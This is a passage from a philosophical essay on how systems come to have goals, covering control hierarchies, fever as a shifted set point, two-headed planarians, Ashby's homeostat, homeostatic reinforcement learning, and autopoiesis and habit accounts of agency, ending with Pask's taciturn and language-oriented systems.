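The arm moves towards *r*, and *r* keeps changing as long as the arm is not pointing at the helicopter. Let *k* be 10 per second and *c* be 2 per second. If the helicopter hovers, the arm comes to rest only when it points straight at the helicopter. If the helicopter crosses the sky at 2 degrees per second, the arm follows one degree behind, and the arm loop's target keeps changing while the pointing loop's target remains a gap of zero. The equations also show why Powers expects higher loops to work more slowly than the loops they adjust. If *c* is more than a quarter of *k*, the arm overshoots whenever the helicopter jumps to a new position, and swings back and forth before it settles.

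Unlike a single loop, a hierarchy of control loops can explain why people resist when an experimenter moves their arm, then move the same arm themselves a second later. Powers thinks human subjects seem so perverse because they give up a lower target to keep a higher one.

A higher level can also leave open how the lower levels reach the result, just as the soldier could point with his other arm. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger, 2007) makes this part of its definition of control from above, in which a higher level uses feedback to obtain an outcome that several different lower-level processes could produce. The paper supports this with an experiment on the enzyme RNase P, which has quite different structures in two species of bacteria. Each version works in the other species, at least under standard growth conditions. This shows that the cell can get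 the same result from different parts, but not that anything in the cell has set that result as a target, since a clock may also run equally well on either of two springs.

### Fever and other moving targets

Fever is a real counterpart to the imaginary case of the soldier. When bacteria infect a person, her immune cells release proteins that lead other cells, many of them in the brain's blood vessels, to make prostaglandin E₂. This acts on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate temperature. At 37°C, her body now reacts as if it were too cold. The blood vessels in her skin narrow, she shivers, and she reaches for another blanket.

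Suppose her temperature levels off at 39°C. Her body then defends 39°C much as it used to defend 37°C. If she cools to 38°C she shivers again, and if the room gets too hot she sweats. When the infection subsides, the prostaglandin level falls. Her body is now warmer than its target, so she sweats and throws off the blankets.

A runner who overheats on a summer afternoon may also reach 39°C, but he sweats and looks for shade at that temperature. His temperature is above his body's target, while the feverish woman's is at hers. Aspirin, which blocks the production of prostaglandins, lowers her temperature but does nothing useful for his. Fever therefore provides the evidence missing from the debate about body weight, since the regulated variable is not the only sign that the target has moved.

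Even animals that produce little body heat can develop a fever. Desert iguanas control their temperature mainly by moving between warm and cool places. In the 1970s, the physiologist Matthew Kluger and his colleagues injected some with bacteria, and the iguanas chose warmer places and became about two degrees hotter. In a later experiment, infected iguanas kept at lower temperatures were more likely to die.

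If heat helps to clear an infection, and clearing the infection removes the signals that raised the temperature, then the arrangement looks like a Powers hierarchy, in which one loop controls the infection and sets the target for temperature as part of its output. The iguanas' survival supports this. But some physiologists doubt that the brain contains a single set point for temperature. They think shivering, sweating and blood flow in the skin have separate loops with separate thresholds, and that a fever shifts these thresholds together. "The set point rises" would then be shorthand for several changes.

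The zoologist Nicholas Mrosovsky introduced the term *rheostasis* for the regulated change of a set point. The animal defends a value at any one time, but that value changes. He called the change reactive if it responds to an event, as fever does, and programmed if it belongs to the animal's life cycle. For example, a junglefowl sitting on her eggs eats little and loses weight even with food beside the nest. If an experimenter withholds food until she is lighter than other hens at the same stage, she later eats enough to reach their weight, but does not return to the weight she had before sitting. She eats more than the other sitting hens while she catches up, so a poor appetite alone does not explain her low weight.

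### Flatworms that regrow two heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. Growth and remodelling stop when the worm has the right shape, which biologists call its *target morphology*. Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University found a way to change this target without changing any genes.

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off worms from a single clone and kept the trunks in a weak solution of octanol for three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions, and so breaks up the pattern of voltages across the body. The researchers then moved the trunks to plain spring water to regenerate.

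Three weeks after the cut, 25 per cent of nearly 600 trunks had grown a head at each end, 72 per cent had become normal-looking worms, and most of the rest had no eyes. Octanol washes out of the tissues within a day, yet when the experimenters cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. The worms kept growing two heads over months of cutting, and also when they reproduced by splitting in two.

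Tufts University's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) reports that the researchers at first assumed the drug had not affected the normal-looking worms. But when they recut 155 of them in plain water, 23 per cent grew two heads. Before the cut, these worms differed from untreated ones in their pattern of voltages, but not in their tissues, stem cells or the activity of key head and tail genes. The dye used to show the voltages covers only the outer twentieth of a millimetre of the worm. A second drug, which changes the voltages in another way, could make two-headed worms regenerate with one head again.

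In a smaller experiment, Durant and colleagues waited two days before adding octanol. By then, all ten worms they examined had turned on a tail gene at the rear wound. After three days in octanol, three of ten treated worms showed no sign of the gene's activity and three more showed less activity. So the drug could reverse tail development after it had begun.

Other results connect voltage with body plan. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that reducing the voltage across cell membranes can produce two-headed worms and increasing it can produce headless ones. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that, in another species, octanol led some worms to grow heads shaped like those of three other species. The genes still supply the channels and everything else the head is made of, but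 the same genes are compatible with more than one body plan.

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, describe planarian tissue as storing an electrical memory of what to build after an injury. They count this memory as a simple mental representation, which need not be conscious. On their view, a system has a goal whenever treating it as having one helps us predict and control it. One sign of such a goal is that a brief, simple intervention can produce a complicated result. They cite an experiment in which a treatment during the first 24 hours led to a year and a half of leg regrowth.

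The leg is good evidence that the animal already had the ability to build it. It is weaker evidence of a stored goal, because a small trigger can start a long sequence of events without one, as when a light push brings down a row of dominoes. Bourrat and Barron note that explanations by goals can be shorter and easier to compute than explanations that go through every step. These advantages don't settle the matter either, because goal explanations could have them even if nothing in the worm stored a goal.

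Babcock and McShea read the same work as support for field theory. They say that the intervention permanently changed an electrical field that guides the cells. The field is outside each cell but inside the worm, and no single part of it contains information about the whole body.

On all these readings, a pattern extends across the body, outlasts the drug and elicits a response from cells. The readings differ on whether anything compares the worm's present shape with a stored one. If something does, growth stops because the two match. Otherwise, each cell might just respond to the voltages around it, and two heads would result.

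The normal-looking worms give some support to the idea that the target is stored. Their voltages were abnormal while their anatomy was normal, so the electrical pattern was not merely an effect of the body's present shape. But it is hard to say what target such a worm had stored. When the experimenters cut these worms again, about a quarter grew two heads and the rest grew one, whereas a single fixed target, like a thermostat's setting, should give the same result each time. If the odds stay the same and two-headed worms never revert, only 46 per cent of the normal-looking worms would still have one head after three more rounds of cutting. It may be better to say that the drug left the network able to settle on either one head or two. A field theorist can easily accept this, but a defender of storage has to allow for an ambiguous memory.

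Worms can also grow two heads without any drug. *A comparative analysis of planarian regeneration specificity reveals tissue polarity contributions* (Cleland, Vu and colleagues, 2025), from another laboratory, examined one-millimetre slices of the species *Girardia sinensis*. Two heads grew on 40 per cent of slices from worms 18 millimetres long, 25 per cent of slices from 12-millimetre worms and none from 6-millimetre worms. A possible reason is a chemical signal, Wnt, that is strongest at the tail and weakens towards the head. If it weakens evenly, a slice contains a sixth of the gradient in the shortest worms but only an eighteenth in the longest, so the two ends of a slice from a long worm are more alike. When Cleland and colleagues used a drug to make the gradient shallower before cutting, more slices grew two heads.

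The researchers conclude that several cues work in parallel. The journal judged that they had over-interpreted some of their results. None of about 400 slices from a different species grew two heads. Still, the slices fit the field interpretation, because the difference between a slice's two ends could determine the outcome without any stored plan.

Both readings concern how a worm keeps to its body plan. If the two-headed shape is now a target, no higher level of control in the worm set it under either reading. The experimenters disconnected the cells for a few days without choosing which worms would grow two heads, and the network settled into a new state by itself.

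### Wants as fields

A person's want fits naturally into Powers's hierarchy as a high-level target, but McShea thinks it is a field. In Duke University's *Teleology*, he applies this to the errand to the post office, where the driver's thoughts wander and her want to post the letter brings them back. McShea suggests that whatever produces thought and behaviour in the brain lies inside some larger structure, which directs it from above. He extends this to preferences, desires, passions and all other feelings. He says that they seem large to us, that they change slowly compared with thoughts, and that we cannot change them just by deciding to.

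McShea also appeals to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that no want follows logically from facts. McShea imagines a purely logical being that sees a bear charging and works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it. The being does nothing, because it does not care. We can use reason to find ways to get what we want, but the wants themselves have to come from something else.

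In *Machine Wanting* (2013), McShea argues that a machine that only performed logic would never want anything. To want, it would need the same structure as other goal-directed systems, in which the part that generates behaviour sits inside a larger field that directs it but has enough freedom to stray and return. McShea allows that this containment could be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate wanting. But he suspects that physical containment works better, in which case wanting might require a new kind of hardware.

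McShea says he is speculating when he proposes that wants are fields and when he extends the idea to all feelings. He also calls his observations about how feelings seem to us impressionistic. He doesn't qualify Hume's argument in this way. But he concludes that wants seem large because they are large, and that they surround consciousness. His observations don't justify that much confidence. A toothache can seem enormous too, and feelings don't always change slowly. A normal person who sees the bear will be terrified within a second.

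Hume's argument, even if correct, does not favour fields over set points, because a setting of 20°C does not follow logically from facts about the room either. Powers also expects high-level targets to change slowly, for the reason shown in the two equations. Powers and McShea differ instead in what they mean by "higher". For Powers, a loop is higher than another if it sets the other's target, whereas for McShea, a structure is higher if it contains, and is larger than, what it directs.

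In 2011, Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice, and the mice began to eat eagerly within minutes. A tiny cluster of cells thus seems able to start a want that controls the whole animal's behavior. McShea could reply that the cluster sets off a much larger pattern of activity, and that this pattern is the want. But until someone identifies a pattern that surrounds the mechanisms it directs, the experiment fits Powers's loops at least as well as McShea's account.

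### Where do the levels end?

Powers admits that finding a higher loop only pushes the question of the ultimate source up a level. We can state the problem as an argument:

1. Every target in a system comes from a controller at a higher level.
2. A controller gives a target to a lower level only in order to reach a target of its own.
3. So above every target there is a higher target.
4. A system has a limited number of levels.
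5. So no system has a target.

The conclusion is false, since at least people have targets. A brain has a finite number of parts, so its levels of control can't go on forever, as rejecting the fourth premise would require. Even an endless series would explain each target only by another target that needs the same kind of explanation.

It is more natural to reject the first premise and say that the highest target is inherited or designed. As *The Engineering of Purpose* points out, the water level in a cistern depends on whoever adjusted the float. Powers thinks an organism's highest targets are inherited conditions for survival. They concern what Ashby called essential variables, such as those that go wrong when an animal is starving. An error in one of these variables sets off what Powers calls *reorganisation*, which changes the lower control loops until the error shrinks. A hungry rat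 may acquire the goal of pressing a lever in this way. Powers accepts that organisms therefore determine their own targets at every level except the highest.

This stops the regress for organisms, because natural selection is not a controller that needs a target of its own. The regress continues for the cistern, because the person who adjusted the float had wants too. The account also leaves unclear which targets are inherited. Powers refuses to rule out any goal at the highest level, even self-actualisation, the fulfilment of one's potential. But if any goal might be inherited, we need independent evidence that a particular one is before we can explain it by inheritance. Two-headed flatworms complicate the idea of inheritance itself, because they pass on their body plan when they split without any change in their genes, and there is no reason to think that selection ever favoured that plan.

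Inheritance also does not settle whether the target is the organism's own. A critic could say that natural selection set the target for body temperature just as a resident sets a thermostat. A good answer is that body temperature is an essential variable for the animal, one it must keep within limits to survive, while the thermostat does not depend on room temperature in this way. But this answer appeals to the animal's need to survive rather than the target's origin.

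Another reply is that the levels form a circle, with each controller getting its target from another, so that none is highest. This avoids the regress, but it can leave the system with no particular state to which it returns. Suppose two rooms have heating and cooling, and each thermostat takes the other room's temperature as its set point. One room starts at 16°C and the other at 22°C. If the two systems respond equally strongly and the walls lose no heat, both rooms end at 19°C. If someone then warms one room by two degrees, both settle at 20°C rather than returning to 19°C. The system always equalises the two temperatures, whatever their shared value turns out to be.

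We can give the circle a definite target by changing the rule. Let each thermostat take half the other room's temperature and add 10 degrees. If the temperatures are *x* and *y*, then

*x* = 10 + *y*/2 and *y* = 10 + *x*/2,

so both rooms settle at 20°C, and they return to it after a disturbance. But that target depends on the 10 and the half, which neither thermostat sets. More complicated circles can have several stable states and end up in one or another depending on their history, rather as the flatworms seem to. The circle then explains why the system stays in its state, but we still have to explain why its parts respond to one another in the way that produces those states.

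The remaining reply also rejects the first premise, but without appealing to inheritance or design. Whatever now sets the highest target might not be a controller, in which case it would not need a target. Many Siberian hamsters lose weight as the days shorten in autumn, and they defend the lower weight if an experimenter temporarily underfeeds them. Day length affects the target but has no goal. Two controllers can also produce a value that neither has as its target. If a heater set to 23°C and an equally strong air conditioner set to 19°C run in one office, then, ignoring the weather, the temperature settles at 21°C and returns there after someone opens a door. Powers called such a compromise a *virtual reference level*. One could object that 21°C is only a settling point, since neither machine compares the temperature with it.

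Field theory fits this reply well because a field can guide something without having a goal. Babcock and McShea give the example of sea turtles, which use the Earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched. They say the field is the turtle's only source of information about the right course. The Earth has no goal for where turtles nest, so there is no further target to explain.

But turtles that hatched on different beaches return to different places in the same magnetic field, so the field alone cannot explain where each turtle goes, just as day length alone cannot explain why a hamster gets lighter in winter and some other animal doesn't. Biologists think a hatchling learns something about the magnetic field at its own beach and uses it years later to find its way back. Natural selection may explain why turtles can learn a beach, but each turtle acquired its particular target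 from the place where it happened to hatch, not from natural selection or a higher controller.

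## Systems that find or form their own target

A sea turtle stores the location of its beach and learned that location itself, but it never compared several beaches and picked the best. Whether it selected its own target depends on whether we mean storing the target, learning it, or choosing it from several options.

- *Storing a target:* something inside the system fixes the target, as the position of the contact does in a thermostat.
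- *Changing a target:* the system's own processes alter the target. For example, a thermostat with a built-in clock can lower its setting every night at eleven.
- *Judging a target:* the system supplies the standard by which one target is better than another. The thermostat with a clock can't do this. The resident chose the night setting to save money, and a setting of 5°C or 30°C would be no worse for the thermostat.

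A system can judge a target without storing it. Someone who forgets numbers might write her savings goal in a notebook and still judge it by what she wants the money for. People who doubt that a thermostat's target is its own usually mean that the thermostat doesn't judge the target.

### Ashby's homeostat

In the 1940s Ashby built the homeostat to show that a machine could find a stable way of working without anyone calculating the right connections in advance. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit produced a current roughly proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and this current pushed on the other three magnets. Depending on how the units were connected, a push to one magnet either led to movements that brought all four back to the centre or set off larger and larger swings.

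A slower feedback replaced bad connections. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved a switch in that unit to a new position. Each switch had 25 positions, which changed the connections by amounts Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches together gave 25⁴, or 390,625, settings. A switch kept stepping until a setting brought its magnet back within the limit.

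Ashby called a system *ultrastable* if it has two kinds of feedback. Fast feedback runs between the system and its surroundings, while slower, intermittent feedback changes how the system reacts, but only when certain variables leave their limits. His definition appears in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. Suppose an engineer connects the pilot the wrong way round to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an aircraft. When the aircraft tips to the right, the automatic pilot tips it further to the right and never corrects the error. A homeostat would make the same mistake at first, but the growing roll would set off its switches, which would step through settings until one levelled the aircraft.

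Ashby tried something similar on the machine itself, with one unit feeding back into itself. When he reversed a connection, the magnet swung past its limit, and the first new switch position happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before the fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine found a setting that was stable with the fibre in place, but that setting stopped working when he removed the fibre.

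A random search of this kind can take a long time. If only one of the 390,625 settings worked, and the machine tried one at random every second, it would need about four and a half days on average. If each switch could find its right position separately, it would take about 100 seconds. A large system can therefore hardly adapt by random switching unless its parts adapt more or less independently.

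Whether the homeostat found its own target depends on what we count as the target. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* suggests that we may interpret the values the machine keeps within limits as its goal or ideal. Ashby fixed those limits when he built the relays, and the machine could not change them. It changed only how it stayed within them, much as the person driving to the post office changes her route when a road is closed.

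But an ultrastable system need not come to rest at the same value each time. Suppose that a variable has to stay between 36 and 38, and that one setting brings it to rest at 36.4 and another at 37.6. The system keeps whichever setting it reaches first, and returns to that resting value after a disturbance. If we count the resting value as the target, the system's own processes have changed its target. But those processes don't compare the two values, and the system would have kept either one. They test only whether the variable stays within its limits, and in the homeostat Ashby supplied that test.

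A system's internal limits also don't determine what it aims at in the outside world. Ashby imagined an ultrastable system that keeps its own variables between 0 and 10 and receives the signal 5*a* − 20, where *a* is some outside quantity. The signal stays within those limits only if *a* is between 4 and 6, so the system keeps *a* in that range. If someone changes the signal to 5*a* + 5, the same system keeps *a* between −1 and 1. Whoever controls how the signal depends on *a* can therefore change the target without changing the limits.

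No engineer sets an organism's limits, but Ashby thought that natural selection could build ultrastable organisms gradually, without their genes having to specify the right reaction to every situation. One of his examples was *Stentor*, a single-celled, trumpet-shaped animal that lives in a tube. When the zoologist Herbert Jennings dropped grains of red dye on it, it did nothing at first. It then bent away, reversed the beating of the hairs around its mouth, and contracted into its tube for about half a minute at a time. Finally it tore itself loose and swam off.

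*Stentor* resembles the homeostat in changing its behaviour until the irritation stops. But it usually bent before it contracted, and contracted before it left, whereas the switches in Ashby's homeostat held random values. An inherited order is more useful than a random one because the animal can try the least disruptive reactions before it gives up its tube. Natural selection therefore supplied this order as well as the limits.

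### Reward as the reduction of a need

The homeostat can lose a good setting as soon as it needs a different one, and then has to search again, whereas an animal can remember that pressing a lever brought water. *Reinforcement learning* explains how a system could learn such things from rewards, but the usual theory takes the rewards as given. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) derives rewards from the body's needs.

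They describe an animal's internal state *H* by variables such as its temperature and its blood glucose, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. Each variable has an ideal value, *h*₁*, *h*₂* and so on. The animal's *drive* measures how far it is from the ideal state:

*D*(*H*) = (Σ|*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*).

The numbers *n* and *m* determine how quickly drive grows as the animal moves away from the ideal. If an outcome changes the internal state by *K*, its reward is the reduction in drive:

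*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*).

The table shows the reward for drinking one unit of water when *n* is 4 and *m* is 2. These numbers are an illustration.

| The animal's state | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units short of water | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 units short of water | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| At its ideal state | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 units short of water and 4 short of food | 22.63 | 18.36 | 4.27 |

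Water is more rewarding to a thirstier animal, less rewarding to one that is also hungry, and has a negative reward for one that has had enough. Keramati and Gutkin show that this holds whenever *n* > *m* > 1, and they cite experiments in which hunger made animals work harder for food and suppressed their other needs. The formula also predicts that animals will be cautious. For an animal 4 units short of water, one certain unit has a reward of 7, while an even chance of two units or nothing has an average reward of 6.

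Their main result is that an animal that maximises its rewards also keeps as close as possible to its ideal state, provided that it discounts the future. Let γ be the discount factor, a number less than 1 by which the animal multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. With time in steps, and *D*ₜ for the drive at step *t*, the total discounted reward is

Σγᵗ(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁) = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)Σγᵗ*D*ₜ₊₁.

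The animal can't change *D*₀, its starting drive, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing the sum on the right, which is its total discounted drive from then on. If γ were 1, the rewards would add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, however far the animal strayed in between. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with a walk between two fixed points on a hill. Climbs cancel descents, so a walker who weighted all moments equally would gain nothing by spending longer at the bottom.

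The theory also explains why animals, unlike an ordinary thermostat, sometimes act before a deviation occurs. In an older experiment, animals received an alcohol injection after the same signal every day. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated animals that followed Keramati and Gutkin's rule learned to do the same, because the warming response reduced the total deviation that followed.

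What an animal finds rewarding can also differ from what it needs. Thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount of water delivered through a tube into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much an outcome will meet a need. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin also add a bonus *T* to the reward for especially tasty food, whatever the animal's needs. Suppose that drive is the square of the deviation from the ideal state and *T* is 4 for each unit of food. An animal at its ideal state that considers one unit at a time will eat two units too many, because the first raises its drive by 1 and the second by 3, both less than the bonus, while a third would raise it by 5. An observer who saw the animal return to this level could easily mistake it for the set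 point.

In this theory the animal stores its ideal state and learns lesser targets, such as pressing a lever, which it judges by how well they reduce drive. But the ideal state is a given in the equations, and Keramati and Gutkin treat it, along with *n* and *m*, as something that evolution adjusts. They avoid the circular claim that animals seek rewards and that rewards are whatever animals seek, because we can measure an animal's temperature without knowing what it wants. They do not explain why deviating from the ideal is bad for the animal.

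They do suggest that drive is equivalent to *surprise*, which measures how improbable an organism's state is. The ideal state is then the most probable one, once evolution has restricted the species to states in which it survives. This connects the ideal with survival, but probability alone cannot make a state good. If every member of a species caught a mild parasite, being ill would be the most probable state.

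Keramati and Gutkin also argue that set points and settling points are mathematically equivalent. For a system with a settling point, we can write a function that is lowest where the system comes to rest, and call that function its drive. This helps us predict where the system will go, but it would also give a lake an ideal depth. They also allow a better use of the equivalence, in which the ideal state summarises what many processes in the body maintain together. The ideal state would then come from how those processes depend on one another.

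### Having a purpose and serving one

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas published a critique of cybernetics that applies to the homeostat as much as to the torpedo. He accused cyberneticists of confusing *serving* a purpose with *having* one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it, and better steering would only make it serve them better. An animal senses and moves as a torpedo does, but it also has needs, because its body keeps breaking down and it has to keep eating to replace what it loses. Jonas pointed out that a feedback machine exists whether it is running or not. A technician can switch off a homeostat and find it intact days later, but a mouse that stopped all its activity for that long would die.

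Some organisms, such as the tiny animals called tardigrades, can dry out, almost cease their chemical activity and revive years later. Jonas's contrast still holds if we apply it to a whole life rather than a short period. Only earlier activity could have built the dried animal, and it must become active again to grow or reproduce, whereas the homeostat never had to do anything to exist.

Other European philosophers of the period made similar criticisms of cybernetics. Nahas (2025) draws on them in *Organisms as Agents* to argue that a goal must originate in an agent to whom it belongs. On this view, a knife's purpose comes from the person who uses it, so comparing her with a knife cannot explain her own purposes. This is plausible, but we still need to say what makes something an agent.

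In the early 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis* for the way a cell continually makes its own parts and boundary. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, recounts that they called living systems purposeless because they thought purposes belonged only to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, partly under Jonas's influence. In an article with Andreas Weber published in 2002, after Varela's death, he held that life has a purpose of its own. Both positions drew on the same facts about cells, so something else had to connect self-production with purpose.

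Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed a connection in 2005. He argued that self-production alone gives only a pass-or-fail standard, since a system is either producing itself or it is not. Consider two cells, one with plenty of fuel and the other an hour from starvation. Both are producing themselves, so by this standard neither is doing better. Di Paolo's missing ingredient is *adaptivity*, the capacity of a system near the limits of its survival to do two things:

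- It responds differently according to whether its state is moving towards a limit or away from it.
- It acts so that movement towards the limit slows down or reverses.

As its fuel runs down, an adaptive cell might swim faster or digest its own reserves. Its situation can therefore be better or worse while it is still alive, and the difference affects what it does. Adaptivity resembles Ashby's slow feedback, but the limits are those within which the system can continue to exist.

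The organisational account extends this to an organism's parts. A heart ought to pump because the liver, lungs and other organs depend on its pumping, and the heart depends on them. The argument for calling an organism's target its own then runs as follows:

1. An organism exists only as long as its own activity replaces the parts it loses.
2. That activity can continue in some conditions and not in others.
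3. So the organism's own activity creates a difference between conditions in which it goes on existing and conditions in which it ends.
4. Conditions in which it goes on existing are better for it.
5. An adaptive organism acts to stay in those conditions.

So an adaptive organism has a target that it judges by a standard of its own.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that continued existence is better for the organism. A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts the wax and turns it into the vapour that burns, but hardly anyone thinks a draught is bad for the flame. Defenders can reply that the flame is not adaptive, since it doesn't respond to the risk of going out by drawing up more wax. But the homeostat regulates itself, and its magnets' positions don't matter to it either. So it is fair to ask why regulation and self-production should create a standard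 together when neither does alone.

The best answer is that an organism regulates itself and will cease to exist if that regulation fails. Someone outside the homeostat has to decide that a magnet at 50 degrees is a failure, whereas a starving cell fails by losing the ability to regulate anything. This difference is real, but a critic can still say that losing an ability is just another event. García-Valdecasas makes the related objection that organisational accounts don't identify who benefits from this activity. He also argues that some non-living chemical reactions meet the definition of autopoiesis without having a goal. His solution is to require processes that sustain each other, like the autogen's.

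### Goals that survival does not settle

Even if the argument succeeds, it seems to show only that organisms have limits, like the homeostat's, and not that they have a target within them. A person can stay alive as a plumber or a violinist, so the need to survive doesn't determine which to become.

Barandiaran and Rama have a good reply for parts of the body. In their version of the organisational account, an organism's parts also depend on how fast each of the others works, so the norm for each part can be much narrower than what survival requires. About five litres of blood a minute is a normal output for the heart of a person at rest. If her heart still pumped only five litres a minute while she ran for a train, it would supply her muscles with too little blood, although she would probably live. The norm for breathing also changes with circumstances, since she needs to breathe faster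 after holding her breath.

The reply works less well for goals of the whole organism. But a standard can belong to a system without ranking every pair of targets. The account can explain why a dung beetle does better to leave the pile than to stay, even if any bearing will do. The beetle stores a bearing without needing to judge it better than the others. A choice between two careers is harder to explain, because people care a great deal which one they take and may be right to care.

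A more serious objection is that some goals work against survival. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually tears its body and dies. Pacific salmon stop eating when they enter fresh water, swim upstream, spawn and die. A political prisoner may refuse food until he starves. If continued existence is the standard, all three seem to be malfunctioning.

We can keep the standard for the bee by applying it to the colony, which produces its workers and may survive because one of them stung a bear. This works less well for the salmon, because a line of ancestors and descendants does not regulate itself as a colony does. Appealing to selection for ancestors that spawned this way would base the standard on history rather than on how the salmon maintains itself now. Nahas suggests instead that an agent pursues a *way of life*, a set of activities that fit together over its whole life cycle. Spawning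 fits the salmon's way of life even though it kills the salmon. But we then have to explain, without appealing to selection, what makes this the salmon's way of life.

The prisoner's refusal to eat needs a different explanation, since he may have no children and belong to no colony, and his ancestors probably did not starve themselves. He judges eating by his political commitments, so if he is maintaining something, it is not his body.

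### Habits that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and Rama suggest that behaviour can maintain itself too. They compare a habit with a river that deepens its bed, which then channels more of the water. Walking the same way to work makes the route easier to follow without thinking, so a person is more likely to take it again.

In 2014 Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran tested this idea in a computer model. They connected a simulated robot's sensors and motors to a controller that had no instructions to reach anything. At each moment, the sensor readings and motor speeds define a point in an abstract space. As the robot moves, the controller leaves markers along the point's path, each recording where the point was and which way it was moving. If the robot later enters a similar situation, nearby markers push it to move as it did before. A marker steadily loses strength but regains it whenever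 the point passes close to it.

Only some patterns can therefore last. Suppose a marker loses one unit of strength a second and gains ten units a second while the robot is near it. If a ten-second loop brings the robot near each marker for two seconds, each marker gains 20 units and loses 10, so the pattern grows stronger. If the loop brings it near each marker for only half a second, each marker gains 5 units and loses 10, so the pattern fades. Egbert and Barandiaran found that under some conditions the robot developed self-sustaining patterns, and that different surroundings produced different habits. These patterns extended through the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings. If someone removed a light that a habit depended on, the robot could no longer repeat the same readings and the habit might die out.

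This is a good model of how a system's own activity could form a target that nobody chose. The designers decided how quickly markers gain and lose strength, but not which loop the robot would settle into. The controller stores part of the pattern and the surroundings supply the rest. But by the habit's only standard, any repeated pattern is as good as any other, even one in which the robot regularly drives into a wall. Barandiaran and Rama accept something like this, and say that a single habit resembles a parasite more than a subject.

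On their view, a subject appears only when many habits depend on one another. A habit can then be bad for the others, as when staying up late makes it harder for someone to get up early and practise the violin. The standard for judging an activity is whether it helps to sustain the network of habits or damages it. The organisational account can apply this standard to the prisoner. His refusal to eat may preserve, at least for a time, the network of commitments that makes him who he is. But his death will end this network too, so the account explains why he starts the strike better than why he continues it until he dies.

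### Goals that form and dissolve

To explain how such a network produces a particular goal, Barandiaran and Rama begin with *attractors*, states or patterns that a system tends towards from a range of starting points, as a ball tends towards the bottom of a bowl. They deny that a goal is just an attractor. If it were, a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. A goal would also persist after the system reached it, whereas the goal of posting a letter disappears once the letter is in the box.

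Barandiaran and Rama instead describe goals as *transient* attractors. They imagine a ball that stretches an elastic blanket as it rolls, which changes the slopes that guide it next. Other things can also prop the blanket up or pull it into new shapes. An organism likewise changes its situation by acting, and when it reaches one goal, the blanket takes a new shape. They locate agency in how the whole organisation shapes the blanket, and warn against identifying the agent with the ball, which just rolls wherever the slopes take it.

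These goals are nested. To post a letter, a person needs both a stamp and a postbox, but if one postbox is full, she can try another. If none is available, she can telephone her friend instead, which serves the same higher goal. The top goal is to maintain the whole network of behaviour, and in Barandiaran and Rama's account it is not stored in any one place. This gives a different answer to the regress of ever-higher controllers, because the top goal is a description of how the network holds together, not another setting that something must adjust.

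They hold that having a goal depends partly on what happens after an action. Success must lead to something else, and failure must have consequences. After failing, an agent might adjust its method, try a different one or abandon the goal for another that fits its higher goals. A washing machine that repeats the same faulty cycle forever does none of these. This requirement addresses a weakness of persistence and plasticity, which describe how a system recovers but not how success or failure affects it.

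Barandiaran and Rama draw their evidence from a mistake that infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy at B in full view. After a few seconds' delay, the infant often reaches for A again. More trials at A make the error more likely, and infants who stand during the B trials make it less often than infants who sit. Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a conflict between the habit of reaching to A and the goal of getting the toy.

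After a failed search at place A, infants look more at the people around them, which suggests that the result violated their expectations. This is good evidence that the infant fell short of its own goal and not just the experimenter's, although an observer who judged only by the reach would conclude that the infant's goal was A. The evidence would be stronger if the infant then went straight to B. Barandiaran and Rama found little published on what infants do immediately after the error, though some psychologists told them that infants sometimes search at B next.

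The account explains well how a system changes its own targets, but it is less clear that maintaining the network is always the right standard for judging them. A monk may leave his order because he has come to think his whole way of life is a mistake, and so give up most of the habits and relationships that made up the network. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish ordinary goal-directed behaviour from *intentional agency*, in which an agent reshapes the field of goals by committing itself to some and not others. The monk clearly does this. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that a deeper part of the network survives, such as his concern for honesty. But if we can always find some part that survives, the standard no longer rules out any target.

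### Goals that a system can state

In 1969 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask extended the notion of a goal to cover systems that can explain their goals, as the monk can tell us why he is leaving. He called thermostats and torpedoes *taciturn* systems, because an observer has to discover or decide what their goals are. He contrasted them with *language-oriented* systems, which can accept a goal when asked, describe their own goals and change them in conversation.

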